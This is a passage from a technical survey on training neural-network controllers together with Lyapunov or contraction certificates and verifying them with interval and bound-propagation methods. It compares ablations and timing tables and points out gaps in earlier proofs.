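Badings and colleagues tested the two changes separately and together. The controller and V each had three hidden layers of 128 units and were trained together. The table shows the average time for the whole loop over ten runs. "Failed" means that at least three of the ten runs exceeded 30 minutes.

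| Method | Pendulum, p = 80% | Pendulum, p = 90% | Pendulum, p = 99.9999% | Triple integrator, p = 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 721 s | failed | failed | failed |
| Tighter Lipschitz bounds | 108 s | 191 s | failed | failed |
| Logarithmic certificate | 226 s | 229 s | 218 s | 1,197 s |
| Both | 77 s | 71 s | 137 s | 454 s |

This is the clearest ablation in the grid-based work. The tighter bounds made the loop almost seven times faster on the pendulum at a probability of 80 percent, and the logarithm made very high probabilities possible. On a planar robot, which has three state variables like the triple integrator, the loop succeeded only with both changes, and only up to 99.99 percent. In preliminary tests with four state variables, five of ten runs succeeded at 99.99 percent within 90 minutes.

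The logarithm lowers L_V, and the improved bounds bring the computed constants of both networks closer to their true values, but neither change itself makes the controller smoother. The bounds also enter the training loss through K, so the four methods may have produced different controllers. The ablation therefore shows how much the size of K matters overall, but not how much of the gain comes from L_π.

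A second experiment comes closer to testing the effect of the controller's own Lipschitz constant. Badings and colleagues had pretrained the controllers in the table with a reinforcement learning method called PPO and a Lipschitz penalty. They then tried four other reinforcement learning methods without the penalty, again with p = 99.9999 percent. On the pendulum, the penalised controllers had taken 137 seconds, while successful settings without the penalty took between 193 and 708 seconds and several others failed. But the learning method, the reward and the settings of the loop also varied, and on the collision-avoidance task one unpenalised controller took 95 seconds, compared with 137 for the penalised ones.

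Longer pretraining also tended to make verification slightly slower. Badings and colleagues suggest that the controllers may have become too specialised in earning reward. If they also became steeper, the formula for K would predict slower verification. A direct test would be to pretrain controllers with one method at several penalty strengths, then compare L_π, the margin and the number of grid points.

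### Proofs and sampled guarantees

A test on random states gives only a statistical guarantee unless Lipschitz constants are used to cover the gaps between those states. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), which deals with noisy continuous-time systems, describes such statistical methods for establishing with high confidence that the conditions hold everywhere except in a small part of the region. That part shrinks as the number of samples grows.

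Such a guarantee needs far fewer points than the 26 billion required to check the smoother controller in the first table on a four-dimensional grid. If V and the controller are fixed and a check of 69,000 new random states finds no violation, one can be 99.9 percent confident that violations fill less than one ten-thousandth of the region. The required number of samples is the same in two dimensions as in eight, and a smoother controller doesn't reduce it.

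But a small set of violations can affect every trajectory. In the two-dimensional running example, a disc of radius 0.01 around the target fills less than one ten-thousandth of the square, yet every trajectory that converges must enter it. If the controller pushes the state outwards throughout that disc, no trajectory starting outside it settles at the target, even though the statistical guarantee can still be correct.

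## What is gained by training on the verifier's own bounds?

The grid-based methods include the margin their verifier requires in the training loss. Certified training similarly adapts the loss to verifiers that use bound propagation, by minimising the certified bound on the violation over a whole box instead of the violation at single states. Shi and colleagues apply this to joint training in CT-BaB (certified training with branch-and-bound). Their controller and Lyapunov function for the planar quadrotor took 49 seconds to verify, compared with 1.1 hours for Yang and colleagues' pair, and the certified region was 16 times larger. But training took 11 times as long, and some of the speed-up comes from passing boxes from training to the verifier.

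### From a violation at a state to a bound on a box

A certified bound is a formula in the network's weights. Interval propagation uses only sums, products, absolute values and ReLUs. Linear propagation also needs the slopes and offsets of the lines around each ReLU, which are simple functions of the bounds l and h on its input. Ordinary backpropagation can therefore calculate how the bound changes with each weight. In their tutorial on α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues call this a key practical advantage over solvers like dReal. Dai and colleagues also get a gradient from their MILP solver, but it is the gradient of the true worst violation, so training on it does not favor weights that give tighter bounds.

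The one-coordinate running example shows the difference. Let x⁺ = x + 0.1u and V(x) = |x|, and give the controller a gain k and a padding weight p:

u = −kx + p·ReLU(x) − p·ReLU(x).

At a positive state x, V changes by −0.1kx, whatever p is (for k up to 10). On a box from a to b, with a positive, interval propagation gives this upper bound on the change:

(b − a) + 0.1p(b − a) − 0.1ka.

On the box from 0.5 to 0.54, with k = 1 and p = 40, V falls by at least 0.05 at every state, so a search for counterexamples finds nothing and the pointwise loss is zero. But the certified bound is 0.15, so the loss on the box is positive. Its derivative is 0.004 with respect to p and −0.05 with respect to k, so gradient descent reduces the padding p and raises the gain k. With k = 1, the proof succeeds once p is below 2.5. A weight penalty would also reduce the padding, but it would lower the gain too.

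What training improves depends on the kind of bound it uses. Linear bound propagation cancels the padding on this box, so its bound is already −0.05 and the loss is zero. Training therefore leaves the padding in place, and the resulting controller would still be hard to verify with interval bounds.

Earlier work on certified training, such as that of Gowal and colleagues, dealt mainly with image classifiers and computed bounds on a small box around each training image. A Lyapunov proof has to cover the whole region of interest, and a single bound over that region would be far too loose to guide training. CT-BaB therefore splits the region during training, much as the verifier does afterwards.

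### How CT-BaB works

For the violation at a state, CT-BaB uses the minimum inside Yang and colleagues' loss. If the certified bound on this violation is zero or negative, the box is settled. Training then goes as follows:

1. Divide the region of interest into a grid of roughly as many boxes as fit in one training batch, which holds 30,000.
2. Compute the certified bound on each box in the batch, and run a ten-step gradient search for the worst state inside it.
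3. Update the weights of the controller and V to reduce the loss.
4. After each pass through the boxes, cut every unsettled box in half.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for up to 15,000 updates, then give the boxes to α,β-CROWN for the final proof.

The loss is the average over the boxes of

ReLU(certified bound + ε) + λ·ReLU(worst violation found + ε),

plus a term for the size of the region. Both ε and λ are 0.0001. The second part can never exceed λ times the first, because the certified bound is at least as large as the violation at any state in the box. Shi and colleagues include the search to remove real counterexamples quickly, so that the certified part can concentrate on making the pair verifiable. With such a small weight, its effect may be slight, and they do not report a run without it.

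The ε term is meant to leave a margin, but as the violation is written, it does so only outside the sublevel set, because inside the set the violation can't fall below zero. The margin inside comes from the certified bound, because a box there keeps affecting the weights until V falls by enough to cover the looseness of the bound on that box.

To choose a cut, CT-BaB tries halving the box along each coordinate, computes the loss on both halves and keeps the cut with the lowest total. A box with six coordinates therefore needs twelve trial halves. The GPU evaluates them in parallel, and fewer boxes need cutting as training goes on. A later update can cause a box that had passed to fail, and CT-BaB then cuts it again.

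*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound* (Shi, Hsieh and Zhang, 2024), the first version of the same paper, plots where the final boxes lie. Most cuts happen where at least one coordinate is close to its equilibrium value. V tends to be small there, which leaves little room for a decrease margin.

To stop training from emptying the sublevel set, CT-BaB fixes ρ at 1 and draws random states from the region of interest. While too few of them are in the sublevel set, it adds 0.1 times the average of

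ReLU(V(x) − ρ + ε)

to the loss, which lowers V at the states outside. The printed formula has +ρ instead of −ρ, which would penalise every state, but the text describes a penalty only where V exceeds ρ − ε. The required share is between 60 and 90 percent for the pendulums and path tracking, and 10 percent for the other systems. Shi and colleagues set it as high as training allows, and it is the only setting they tune for each system.

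Unlike Yang and colleagues' region term, this one needs no LQR solution. In the first version, Shi and colleagues also train every network from random weights, without initializing the controller with LQR.

### Verification times and certified regions

α,β-CROWN normally starts from the whole region of interest and makes its own cuts. Shi and colleagues modified it to load the boxes from training, so that it only has to split those still unsettled, at most 6 percent of them. They timed the verifier both ways:

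| System | Yang and colleagues: time | CT-BaB: time without loaded boxes | CT-BaB: time with loaded boxes | Yang and colleagues: region | CT-BaB: region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 33 s | 12.4 s | 1.8 s | 239 | 505 |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 25 s | 12.0 s | 2.2 s | 187 | 458 |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 94 s | 48.8 s | 5.3 s | 6.3 | 12.2 |
| Path tracking, strong steering | 39 s | 19.2 s | 3.0 s | 18.3 | 20.8 |
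| Path tracking, weak steering | 34 s | 17.2 s | 3.6 s | 10.5 | 14.0 |
| Cart-pole | no model | 68 s | 2.7 s | no model | 1.35 |
| Planar take-off and landing aircraft | no model | 109 s | 16 s | no model | 47 |
| Planar quadrotor | 1.1 hours | 144 s | 49 s | 3.3 | 54.4 |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8.9 hours | over 12 hours | 0.8 hours | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

On the quadrotor without lidar, the newly trained controller and Lyapunov function made verification about 27 times faster, and loading the boxes made it another 3 times faster. On the pendulums and path tracking, the new pairs sped up verification by a factor of 2 to 3, and loading the boxes sped it up by a factor of 5 to 9. These shorter runs are less informative because much of their time may go into starting the verifier.

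On the quadrotor with lidar, the whole measured speed-up depends on the loaded boxes. Without them, verification timed out after 12 hours, whereas Yang and colleagues' pair took 8.9 hours. But the new pair's region is 164 times larger, so the timeout doesn't mean the new pair would be slower to verify over a region of the same size.

The region grows much less in width than in volume. In eight dimensions, a region with 164 times the volume is on average about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. It still fills only about a tenth of a percent of the region of interest. For the other quadrotor, which has six state variables, a 16-fold increase in volume makes the region about 1.6 times as wide.

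### Why the loaded boxes help so much

Loading the boxes from training saves the verifier some work, but too little to explain the speed-up. For the quadrotor with lidar, training supplied 20 million boxes. The verifier processes roughly a million boxes a second, so it could bound that many in about 20 seconds. After loading them, it visited another 2.7 billion boxes and finished in 0.8 hours. At the same speed, a 12-hour run without them would have covered about 40 billion boxes and still not finished.

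One likely reason is that training makes better cuts. It tests a cut along every coordinate, while α,β-CROWN's usual rules choose a coordinate using the box's widths or the coefficients of its linear bound. Another is that training has adjusted the weights to make the bounds tight on these particular boxes, so the bounds may be looser on boxes of similar size with different edges. Running the verifier with the training rule for choosing cuts, but without the loaded boxes, would help separate these explanations.

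### How much comes from the certified loss

CT-BaB also uses a different region term and a fixed ρ, and splits the region during training, so the factor of 27 on the quadrotor does not measure the effect of the certified bounds alone. Shi and colleagues report no run that keeps these features but replaces the certified loss with a pointwise one.

The speedup also changed between versions of the paper. Without loaded boxes, verifying the quadrotor took 11.5 minutes in the first version and takes 144 seconds in the current one. The first time is about 6 times faster than for Yang and colleagues' pair, close to the factor of 5 in Li and colleagues' tutorial. The baseline times are the same in both versions, as is the volume of the certified region (54.39), but training ended with 34 million boxes in the first and 29 million in the current one. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement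 comes from better training and how much from changes to the verifier or its settings.

In the first version, training did little to speed up verification on the pendulums and path tracking. Verification time fell from 33 to 32 seconds for the pendulum with the strong motor and rose from 25 to 26 seconds for the one with the weak motor. For path tracking, it fell from 39 to 31 seconds with strong steering and from 34 to 27 with weak steering. Shi and colleagues attributed the small gains to the time needed to start α,β-CROWN and to poor use of the GPU on easy problems.

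The first version also used κ = 0 for the quadrotor, as Yang and colleagues had done. The verified condition then allows V to stay constant from one step to the next, so it proves that trajectories remain in the region but not that they converge. The current version defines κ as positive but doesn't give its value for the quadrotor. In the first version, Shi and colleagues also lowered ρ from 1 in training to 0.9 for the quadrotor's verification, which made the proof easier but the region slightly smaller.

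### What the splitting ablation found

The only ablation is in the first version, and it tests the splitting on the planar quadrotor. One variant starts with a much finer grid, about 20 pieces along each coordinate, and never splits it further. The other splits boxes during training, but always across the longest side. The table gives the share of boxes settled at the end of training, first for all boxes and then without those proved to lie outside the sublevel set. The last column gives the volume of the sublevel set, which is a certified region only for the full method.

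| Method | Boxes | Settled, all boxes | Settled, boxes that may touch the sublevel set | Final proof | Volume of sublevel set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 34 million | 88.2% | 87.0% | Yes | 54.39 |
| Fixed fine grid | 65 million | 99.95% | 38.3% | No | 0.08 |
| Cuts across the longest side | 20 million | 90.1% | 55.6% | No | 0.0095 |

Certified bounds alone were not enough on this system. With the fixed grid, training satisfied the conditions on nearly every box by shrinking the sublevel set, and it failed on most of the boxes that still overlapped the set. Giving the region term more weight didn't help, because training then failed to converge and left many real counterexamples.

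The choice of cut matters more during training than in ordinary verification. A poor cut slows an ordinary verifier without changing the controller or V, but during training it leaves the bound loose, which may lead to the states in that box being pushed out of the region.

### The cost of training

Certified training moves some of the work from verification to training. The totals below include both, with the CT-BaB verifier using the loaded boxes.

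| System | Yang and colleagues: training | Yang and colleagues: total | CT-BaB: training | CT-BaB: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 8.4 min | 8.9 min | 1.7 min | 1.7 min |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 7.3 min | 8.8 min | 11.8 min | 11.9 min |
| Path tracking, strong steering | 12.4 min | 13.1 min | 3.3 min | 3.4 min |
| Planar quadrotor | 8.1 min | 1.24 hours | 1.5 hours | 1.51 hours |
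| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 7.5 min | 9.02 hours | 2.0 hours | 2.8 hours |

On the planar quadrotor without lidar, the total time for training and verification rose by about a fifth, even though verification fell from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds. The pendulum with only an angle sensor also took longer overall. The quadrotor with lidar took less than a third as long, because the two hours of extra training were short compared with the original verification time.

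Yang and colleagues' training time barely depends on the system, while CT-BaB's grows with the number of boxes. However, each further verification run takes little time with CT-BaB. If a designer wants to try a second value of ρ on the planar quadrotor, the total time rises to about 2.3 hours with Yang and colleagues' pair but stays at about 1.5 hours with CT-BaB's.

Shi and colleagues present one trained controller and Lyapunov function per system, so their results don't show how reliably training succeeds. They note that the final verification may still fail, in which case one can continue training and try again.

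### When zero loss is already a proof

CT-BaB still needs a separate verifier because some boxes remain unverified when training ends. *Training with Hard Constraints* uses a similar loss but trains until every box is verified, so reaching zero loss completes the proof. Its certificates are continuous-time versions of the reach-avoid certificates of Žikelić and colleagues.

For each condition on the certificate V, the method computes a certified bound on the violation in every relevant box and adds up the positive bounds. The condition that V must fall on average involves V's first and second derivatives, so V must be a smooth network. The method also propagates intervals through a computation graph for those derivatives. It can train a controller together with V because the same graph contains the controller.

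The paper also proves a converse, that if V satisfies every condition as a strict inequality, the loss on V tends to zero as the boxes shrink. The decrease condition can hold strictly because V doesn't have to decrease inside the target set.

To limit the number of boxes, the method keeps a separate set for each condition. At regular intervals it splits only the boxes with the largest violations, and it occasionally merges neighbouring boxes. CT-BaB splits every unsettled box and never merges any. Even so, the method is practical only up to about five state variables.

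### Certified training for contraction

In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) train on certified bounds for a system with ten state variables, but they prove a different property, contraction. A system is contracting if the distance between any two of its trajectories shrinks exponentially. For ẋ = −x, for example, the distance shrinks like e⁻ᵗ. Contraction is useful when a drone has to follow a moving reference instead of settling at a fixed state.

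The proof looks at a tiny displacement δ between two neighbouring trajectories. It changes at the rate Jδ, where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of the controlled system's velocity with respect to the state. The squared length of δ is measured as δᵀM(x)δ, where M, called the metric, is a positive-definite matrix that may vary with the state. This length shrinks at rate c or faster if the matrix

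S = MJ + JᵀM + Ṁ + 2cM

has no positive eigenvalue, where Ṁ is the rate at which M changes along the motion. The quantity δᵀMδ plays the role of a Lyapunov function for the displacement. Harapanahalli and colleagues use one network for the controller and another for M, and train them together.

Contraction avoids one of the main difficulties of a Lyapunov proof, which is that the margin vanishes at the equilibrium, so the verifier needs ever smaller boxes around it. For ẋ = −x with M = 1 and c = 0.5, S is −1 at every state, including the equilibrium.

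Bounding S directly gives loose results because the same quantities appear in it several times. To reduce this, Harapanahalli and colleagues write M as ΘᵀΘ plus a small multiple of the identity, and bound a matrix G for which S = G + Gᵀ. With one state variable, and leaving out the small multiple, the two expressions are

S = Θ²J + JΘ² + ΘΘ̇ + Θ̇Θ + 2cΘ²

2G = 2Θ(Θ̇ + Θ(J + c)).

S and 2G are equal at every state, but interval arithmetic gives them different bounds. Suppose Θ is between 0.5 and 1, Θ̇ is between −2 and −1.5, J is between −1 and 1, and c is 0.5. Interval arithmetic then puts S between −5.75 and 1.5, which does not prove contraction, and 2G between −5 and 0, which does. This is the same dependency problem as in the padded controller, but here rewriting the condition reduces it without changing any weights.

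With ten state variables, bound propagation gives an interval for each of G's 100 entries. The verifier needs the largest eigenvalue that the symmetric part of any matrix within those intervals can have. Trying every combination of interval endpoints would mean checking 2¹⁰⁰ matrices, more than 10³⁰. A theorem on interval matrices reduces the number to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, because the worst choice of entries for a given vector depends only on the signs of its coordinates. A GPU can check these matrices in parallel.

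The loss is the amount by which this eigenvalue exceeds zero, plus a penalty if M becomes too large. As in *Training with Hard Constraints*, a loss of zero on every box is a proof.

Harapanahalli and colleagues test the method on a quadrotor moving in three dimensions. Its state consists of position, velocity, thrust and three angles, and the controller sets how fast the thrust and angles change. Both networks have two hidden layers of 32 units. Training starts on a region 1 percent as wide as the final one in each direction and enlarges it whenever the loss reaches zero. Training divides each region into 100 boxes by splitting only the roll and pitch angles. Training and proof together took 644 seconds on a desktop graphics card, including 62 seconds to compile the code.

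A hundred boxes is far fewer than the 29 million CT-BaB used for six state variables. The constant margin probably helps, and so does the model, whose accelerations depend only on thrust, roll and pitch, so the other seven variables affect the proof mainly through the two networks. Harapanahalli and colleagues don't train the same system on counterexamples or on bounds of S, so the experiment doesn't measure how much either the certified loss or the use of G contributes.

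They also prove less than a certified region of attraction. Under their condition, trajectories approach each other while they stay in the region, but they aren't guaranteed to stay there. In simulation, some left and later returned. The method also doesn't limit the control inputs, whereas CT-BaB clamps them to what the motors can deliver.

A stronger guarantee holds for starting states close enough to a reference trajectory that stays far enough from the region's boundary. In its simplest form, if a ball of radius R around every reference state fits inside the region, any start within √(a/b)·R of the reference is safe, where a and b are the lower and upper limits on M's eigenvalues. The metric must also satisfy a condition on how the inputs enter the system. In the experiment, a is 1 and b is 50, so the safe distance is about 0.14R. Roll and pitch extend only π/8, or 0.39 radians, from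 level, so R is at most 0.39 and the safe distance at most about 0.056. The region extends 10 units from the centre in each position coordinate, so this simple guarantee covers only a tiny part of it. The exact guarantee may cover more, but computing it requires searching for shortest paths under the metric.

### The limit set by dimension

CT-BaB's initial boxes quickly become coarser as dimensions are added. About 58,000 boxes divide each coordinate of the two-dimensional pendulum into roughly 240 pieces. About 46,000 divide each coordinate of the six-dimensional quadrotor into an average of six, and 44,000 divide each coordinate of the eight-dimensional one into fewer than four. Training then has to refine these coarse grids by splitting boxes.

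The boxes left unsettled after training also become harder to settle. For each one, α,β-CROWN visited on average about 50 further boxes for the planar take-off and landing aircraft, 120 for the planar quadrotor and 2,200 for the quadrotor with lidar. The lidar system has two more state variables than the other two, but it also has an extra network to bound, so dimension may not explain the whole increase.

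Shi and colleagues list the restriction to low-dimensional systems as a limitation and say that verification may be infeasible if the dimension is too high. They suggest splitting on the networks' internal units during training, as verifiers for image classifiers do. This could reduce the number of boxes if only a few units cause most of the looseness in the bounds, but they have not tested it.

Contraction training needs far fewer boxes, but the number of matrices in its eigenvalue check also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With ten, each training step on 100 boxes involves about 100,000 small matrices, or about 1,000 per box. With twenty, a single box would need about a million larger ones.

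## Did the early systems prove what they claimed?

The early systems for joint training all left gaps between what the researchers claimed and what the verifier checked, and a short verification time means little when such gaps exist. Most of them are close to the equilibrium, where the Lyapunov function V barely changes and a solver can't distinguish a tiny decrease from a tiny increase. Others come from replacing the real system with a model or from mistakes in code.

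### The ball around the target

Chang and colleagues state that once their falsifier finds no counterexample, "the controlled nonlinear system is provably stable". But they had the solver dReal search only states where x₁² + … + xₙ² is at least ε, which leaves out a ball of radius √ε around the target. Their reported values of ε give a radius of 0.2 for the pendulum and 0.1 for the other three systems. They describe disturbances inside the ball as "physically insignificant", although for the pendulum 0.2 radians is more than 11 degrees.

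The check still proves that trajectories starting in any sublevel set that contains the ball and lies inside the domain reach the ball in finite time. This is because V falls at some minimum rate outside the ball. A trajectory may leave the ball again, but V can't then exceed its largest value on the ball. How far the state can stray depends on the shape of V. If V = x₁² + 100x₂², its largest value on a ball of radius 0.2 is 4, and the set where V ≤ 4 extends 2 units along the first coordinate, so the state could repeatedly move out to ten times the ball's radius.

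Chang and colleagues' sublevel set is itself invariant. Yang and colleagues list it among those that might not be, but their objection applies only in discrete time.

dReal's numerical tolerance of 0.01 doesn't weaken the result either, but it helps explain why the ball was needed. If V is the squared distance to the target, dReal may report that V is not positive wherever V ≤ 0.01, that is, everywhere within 0.1 of the target. More training with the same V can't remove these reports.

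A different adjustment does weaken the result. After training, Chang and colleagues slightly relaxed the Lyapunov conditions for a ducted-fan aircraft with six state variables and for the jointed balancing robots, to avoid numerical problems in dReal. They don't report by how much. If they replaced V̇ < 0 with V̇ < 0.001, for instance, V could rise slowly forever. They therefore proved the original conditions only for the pendulum and path following, which each have two state variables.

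### Functions that pass the check and prove nothing

Excluding a ball around the target from verification can hide a complete failure. Take the system ẋ = x on the interval from −1 to 1, where every nonzero state moves away from the target at 0. Let V rise from 0 at the target to 2 at a distance of 0.1, then fall steadily to 1.1 at a distance of 1. V is positive everywhere except at the target, and V̇ is negative outside the ball of radius 0.1 because V falls as the state moves outwards. A verifier that skips the ball therefore finds no violation, although the system is unstable.

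An additional check that some sublevel set contains the whole ball without reaching the edge of the domain would catch this. No sublevel set does so here, because any threshold high enough to include the ball includes the entire interval.

Lu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases*, found such functions in practice. They reran Chang and colleagues' method, and a later variant for unknown dynamics by Zhou and colleagues, on 150 versions of the pendulum and 90 of path following, with excluded balls of radius 0.2 and 0.1. In some of the pairs that passed, the minimum of V was slightly away from the target and trajectories settled nearby. In others, V rose in a small area around the target that the ball covered. In still others, V was not a Lyapunov function at all. Lu and colleagues don't report how common each outcome was.

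Chang and colleagues' method passed the check on 55 percent of the pendulum versions (89 percent with an extra loss term that shapes V) and on none of the path-following versions. These rates count every pair that passed, so the share with true Lyapunov functions may be lower.

Lu and colleagues' own method has no excluded ball, but it doesn't give a proof, because it checks the decrease condition only on a grid of states 0.001 or 0.002 apart and has no Lipschitz argument to cover the states in between. They also say that their V is positive by design, but the formula they print doesn't guarantee this. The term meant to guarantee it depends on the square of the summed deviations, (x₁ + x₂)² in two dimensions, which is zero wherever x₁ = −x₂. Their reruns are still good evidence that excluded balls cause trouble.

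### Attempts to reproduce the results

Yang and colleagues write that Chang and colleagues' method struggled beyond two dimensions, and they link to a public report of errors and reproducibility problems. They don't say in their paper what the errors were or which results they affect.

When Wu and colleagues reran Chang and colleagues' method on the pendulum without a torque limit, every run succeeded, in 28 seconds on average. With a limit of 6 newton metres, which is still about eight times gravity's largest torque, only 20 percent succeeded within ten minutes. On path tracking, all runs succeeded over a disc of radius 1 and 80 percent over a disc of radius 1.5. No run succeeded on the cart-pole or on the planar take-off and landing aircraft. The two-dimensional results therefore seem reproducible, at least in settings close to the original ones, but Lu and colleagues' failures on path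 following suggest that the method is sensitive to the details.

Reviewers of Chang and colleagues' NeurIPS paper had anticipated part of this. One thought the experiments would be hard to reproduce from the information given and asked how often the method failed. Another wanted more discussion of its limitations. In the summary of the reviews, Chang and colleagues were asked for better experiments and a fuller discussion of how general the method was. No reviewer mentioned the excluded ball, although the paper defines it openly.

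### A proof about a model of the robot

Dai and colleagues describe their MILP check as exact, but it is exact only for their network model of the dynamics. V sometimes rose under the 3D quadrotor's original equations. They respond that LQR's quadratic V, which is valid for a linear approximation, can also rise on the true system.

The comparison is only partly fair. For smooth dynamics, the error of a linear approximation shrinks with the square of the distance to the target, which is faster than the distance itself. LQR therefore stabilises the true system if it starts close enough. Dai and colleagues shift their network so that it is exact at the target, but its slope there can be wrong. The network's error then shrinks only in proportion to the distance, and nothing guarantees that it is small enough.

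Requiring V to fall by a larger margin could make up for the model's error. If the true next state is always within e of the predicted one, and V has Lipschitz constant L, then V at the true next state is at most Le higher than predicted. It is therefore enough to prove that V falls by more than Le in the model. In the one-coordinate running example, with x⁺ = 0.9x and V = |x|, V falls by 0.1|x|, so if e is 0.01, the proof covers only states more than 0.1 from the target. The mean squared error of 10⁻⁴ on the 3D quadrotor corresponds to a typical error of about 0.01, and the worst error is probably larger.

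Lu and colleagues, following Zhou and colleagues, give a formula for this margin in continuous time. The model's error at any state is at most

ε + (K + K′)δ,

where ε is the largest error at the sampled states, δ is the spacing of the samples, and K and K′ are Lipschitz constants of the true dynamics and the model. Multiplying this bound by the largest slope of V gives the required margin. The hard part is K, because someone has to know how steep the true dynamics are before the guarantee means anything. A fixed margin also can't hold at the equilibrium, so this repair leaves out a neighbourhood again.

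Dai and colleagues also accept a controller and Lyapunov function once the solver's worst violation is around 10⁻⁶ instead of zero. This gap is much smaller, because if V(x⁺) can exceed (1 − κ)V(x) by up to 10⁻⁶, V still shrinks until it is about 10⁻⁶/κ, or 10⁻⁵ when κ = 0.1.

One could close this gap completely for their piecewise linear networks. Close enough to the target, the only kinks pass through the target itself, so halving the distance to the target halves both V and the amount by which it falls. So if V falls by a tenth everywhere on the surface of a small enough box around the target, it falls by a tenth everywhere inside.

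Some work from the same period had weaker evidence. Yang and colleagues list *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (2020), by Jin, Wang and colleagues, among methods that do well in experiments but don't provide formal guarantees. A grid check gives a proof only if someone computes an upper bound on the networks' Lipschitz constants. A theorem that only assumes such a bound may be correct but not apply to the trained controller.

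### A sublevel set that is not invariant

Dai and colleagues also write that sublevel sets of V inside the verified box are guaranteed to be invariant. In discrete time this can fail, even when every function is continuous and piecewise linear. Take the box from −3 to 3 and let V have these values, with straight lines between them:

| State x | −6 | −4 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
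| V(x) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

Suppose the controlled system moves a positive state x to −2x and a negative state x to 0.9x. V then falls at every state in the box except the target. The smallest value of V on the edge of the box is 3, so Dai and colleagues' rule sets ρ = 3. The state x = 2 is in the sublevel set, since V(2) = 1. Its next state, −4, is outside the box, although V is only 0.5 there. The proof does not cover states outside the box, and the state may never come back.

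The problem is caused by the second valley of V, around x = 2. The sublevel set has two pieces, one from −3 to 0.5 and one from 1.6 to 3. Only the second piece, which does not contain the target, is unsafe.

This is true in general if the controlled system is continuous. The next states of all the points in the target's piece form a connected set that includes the target. V is below ρ at all of these next states and at least ρ on the edge of the box, so the set cannot cross the edge. The target's piece is therefore invariant, and a quadratic V has no other pieces. So Dai and colleagues' claim is wrong as they state it, but their certified regions are sound for the model if the sublevel sets are connected.

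Wu and colleagues' repair, which sets ρ below the smallest value of V in a band around the box, works without any such condition, but it can shrink the certified region a lot. In the example, one step from the box can reach −6, so ρ has to drop from 3 to 0.5. The certified region then runs only from −0.5 to about 0.08, while the piece of the original set containing the target runs from −3 to 0.5.

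### Convergence to a small box

Wu and colleagues leave out a neighbourhood of the equilibrium too, but they work out what a proof without it is worth. They call a pair ε-stable if V is zero at the equilibrium and, at every state in the region where some coordinate is at least ε from its equilibrium value, V is positive and falls by at least a fixed amount ζ in one step. Their theorem then has three parts, for starting states in an invariant sublevel set:

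1. The state enters the small box, where every coordinate is within ε, after at most about V(x₀)/ζ steps. Otherwise V would become negative outside the box.
2. From then on V stays at or below c₂ε, and the state returns to the small box again and again.
3. For any distance η, a small enough ε guarantees that the state eventually stays within η of the equilibrium.

The constant in the second part limits how far one step can carry the state out of the small box. It is

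c₂ = max(L_V, 1) · L_f · max(1, L_π + c₁),

where L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of V, the dynamics and the controller, and c₁ε bounds the error in the controller's output at the equilibrium. In the one-coordinate running example, with u = −x and V = |x|, c₂ is 1.1. With ε = 0.1, V therefore ends up at or below 0.11.

A steeper controller can make this part useless. If L_π is 9 and L_V is 2, c₂ is 19.8, so the bound on V is 1.98. The theorem also requires a box of half-width c₂ε, which is also 1.98, to fit inside the region of interest, and it doesn't fit if that region runs from −1 to 1. Then only the first part of the theorem applies, so the state is guaranteed to visit the small box but may not stay near it.

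The third part holds for a fixed pair as ε shrinks, and each smaller ε needs a new verification run. In the experiments ε was 0.1. The table compares the excluded sets with the regions that each group checked:

| Source | System | State dimension | Excluded share of the width | Excluded share of the volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Chang and colleagues | Path following | 2 | 12.5% | 1.6% |
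| Chang and colleagues | Two-link robot | 4 | 20% | 0.16% |
| Wu and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | 0.8% | 0.007% |
| Wu and colleagues | Path tracking | 2 | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Wu and colleagues | Cart-pole | 4 | 10% | 0.01% |
| Wu and colleagues | Planar take-off and landing aircraft, as intended | 6 | 10% | 0.0001% |

For two of Wu and colleagues' systems, the proof brings the state from a small region into the excluded box, which is roughly half as wide. The certified regions are much smaller than the regions they checked, with an average volume of 0.021 for the cart-pole and 0.011 for the aircraft. Cubes with these volumes would be 0.38 and 0.47 wide, and the excluded box is 0.2 wide. Wu and colleagues quote the box's volume for three of their systems, which makes the exclusion look negligible in higher dimensions.

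### The aircraft result

Wu and colleagues presented their method as the first automated one to produce a provably stable controller for the PVTOL aircraft. Yang and colleagues later found a mistake in the code.

The verifier was supposed to check every state whose largest coordinate, in absolute value, was between 0.1 and 1. The code instead required every coordinate to be at least 0.1 in absolute value, so it skipped any state with even one coordinate close to zero, such as a level aircraft far from the target.

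In two dimensions, the intended rule leaves out a small central square covering 1 percent of the area, while the faulty rule leaves out a cross covering 19 percent. In six dimensions, the intended rule leaves out 0.0001 percent of the box. The faulty rule leaves out 47 percent, because only 0.9⁶, or 53 percent, of the box has all six coordinates far enough from zero.

The effect on the certified region was probably much worse, because that region lies close to the target. If the region were a cube 0.47 wide, the verifier would have checked less than 4 percent of it. This is only a rough estimate, since the real region isn't a cube, but the check clearly didn't support the claim.

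Yang and colleagues reproduced the published results with the faulty code, which was still in the version available on 10 December 2023. Wu and colleagues corrected it in a version released on 29 December. Yang and colleagues found that training on the aircraft no longer succeeded with the correct region. This removes the evidence for the aircraft but doesn't affect the results for the other three systems. Shi and colleagues later verified a controller for the aircraft using certified training.

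### Closing the gap near the target

In continuous time, a second and simpler proof can often fill the excluded ball. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, derive conditions that an SMT solver can check, both for stability near the equilibrium and for a larger region of attraction. Near the equilibrium, the obstacle is that V̇ itself goes to zero. A mean-value argument gets around it in four steps, with the equilibrium at the origin:

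1. Write the controlled system as ẋ = Ax + g(x), where A is the matrix of partial derivatives at the equilibrium and g is what remains.
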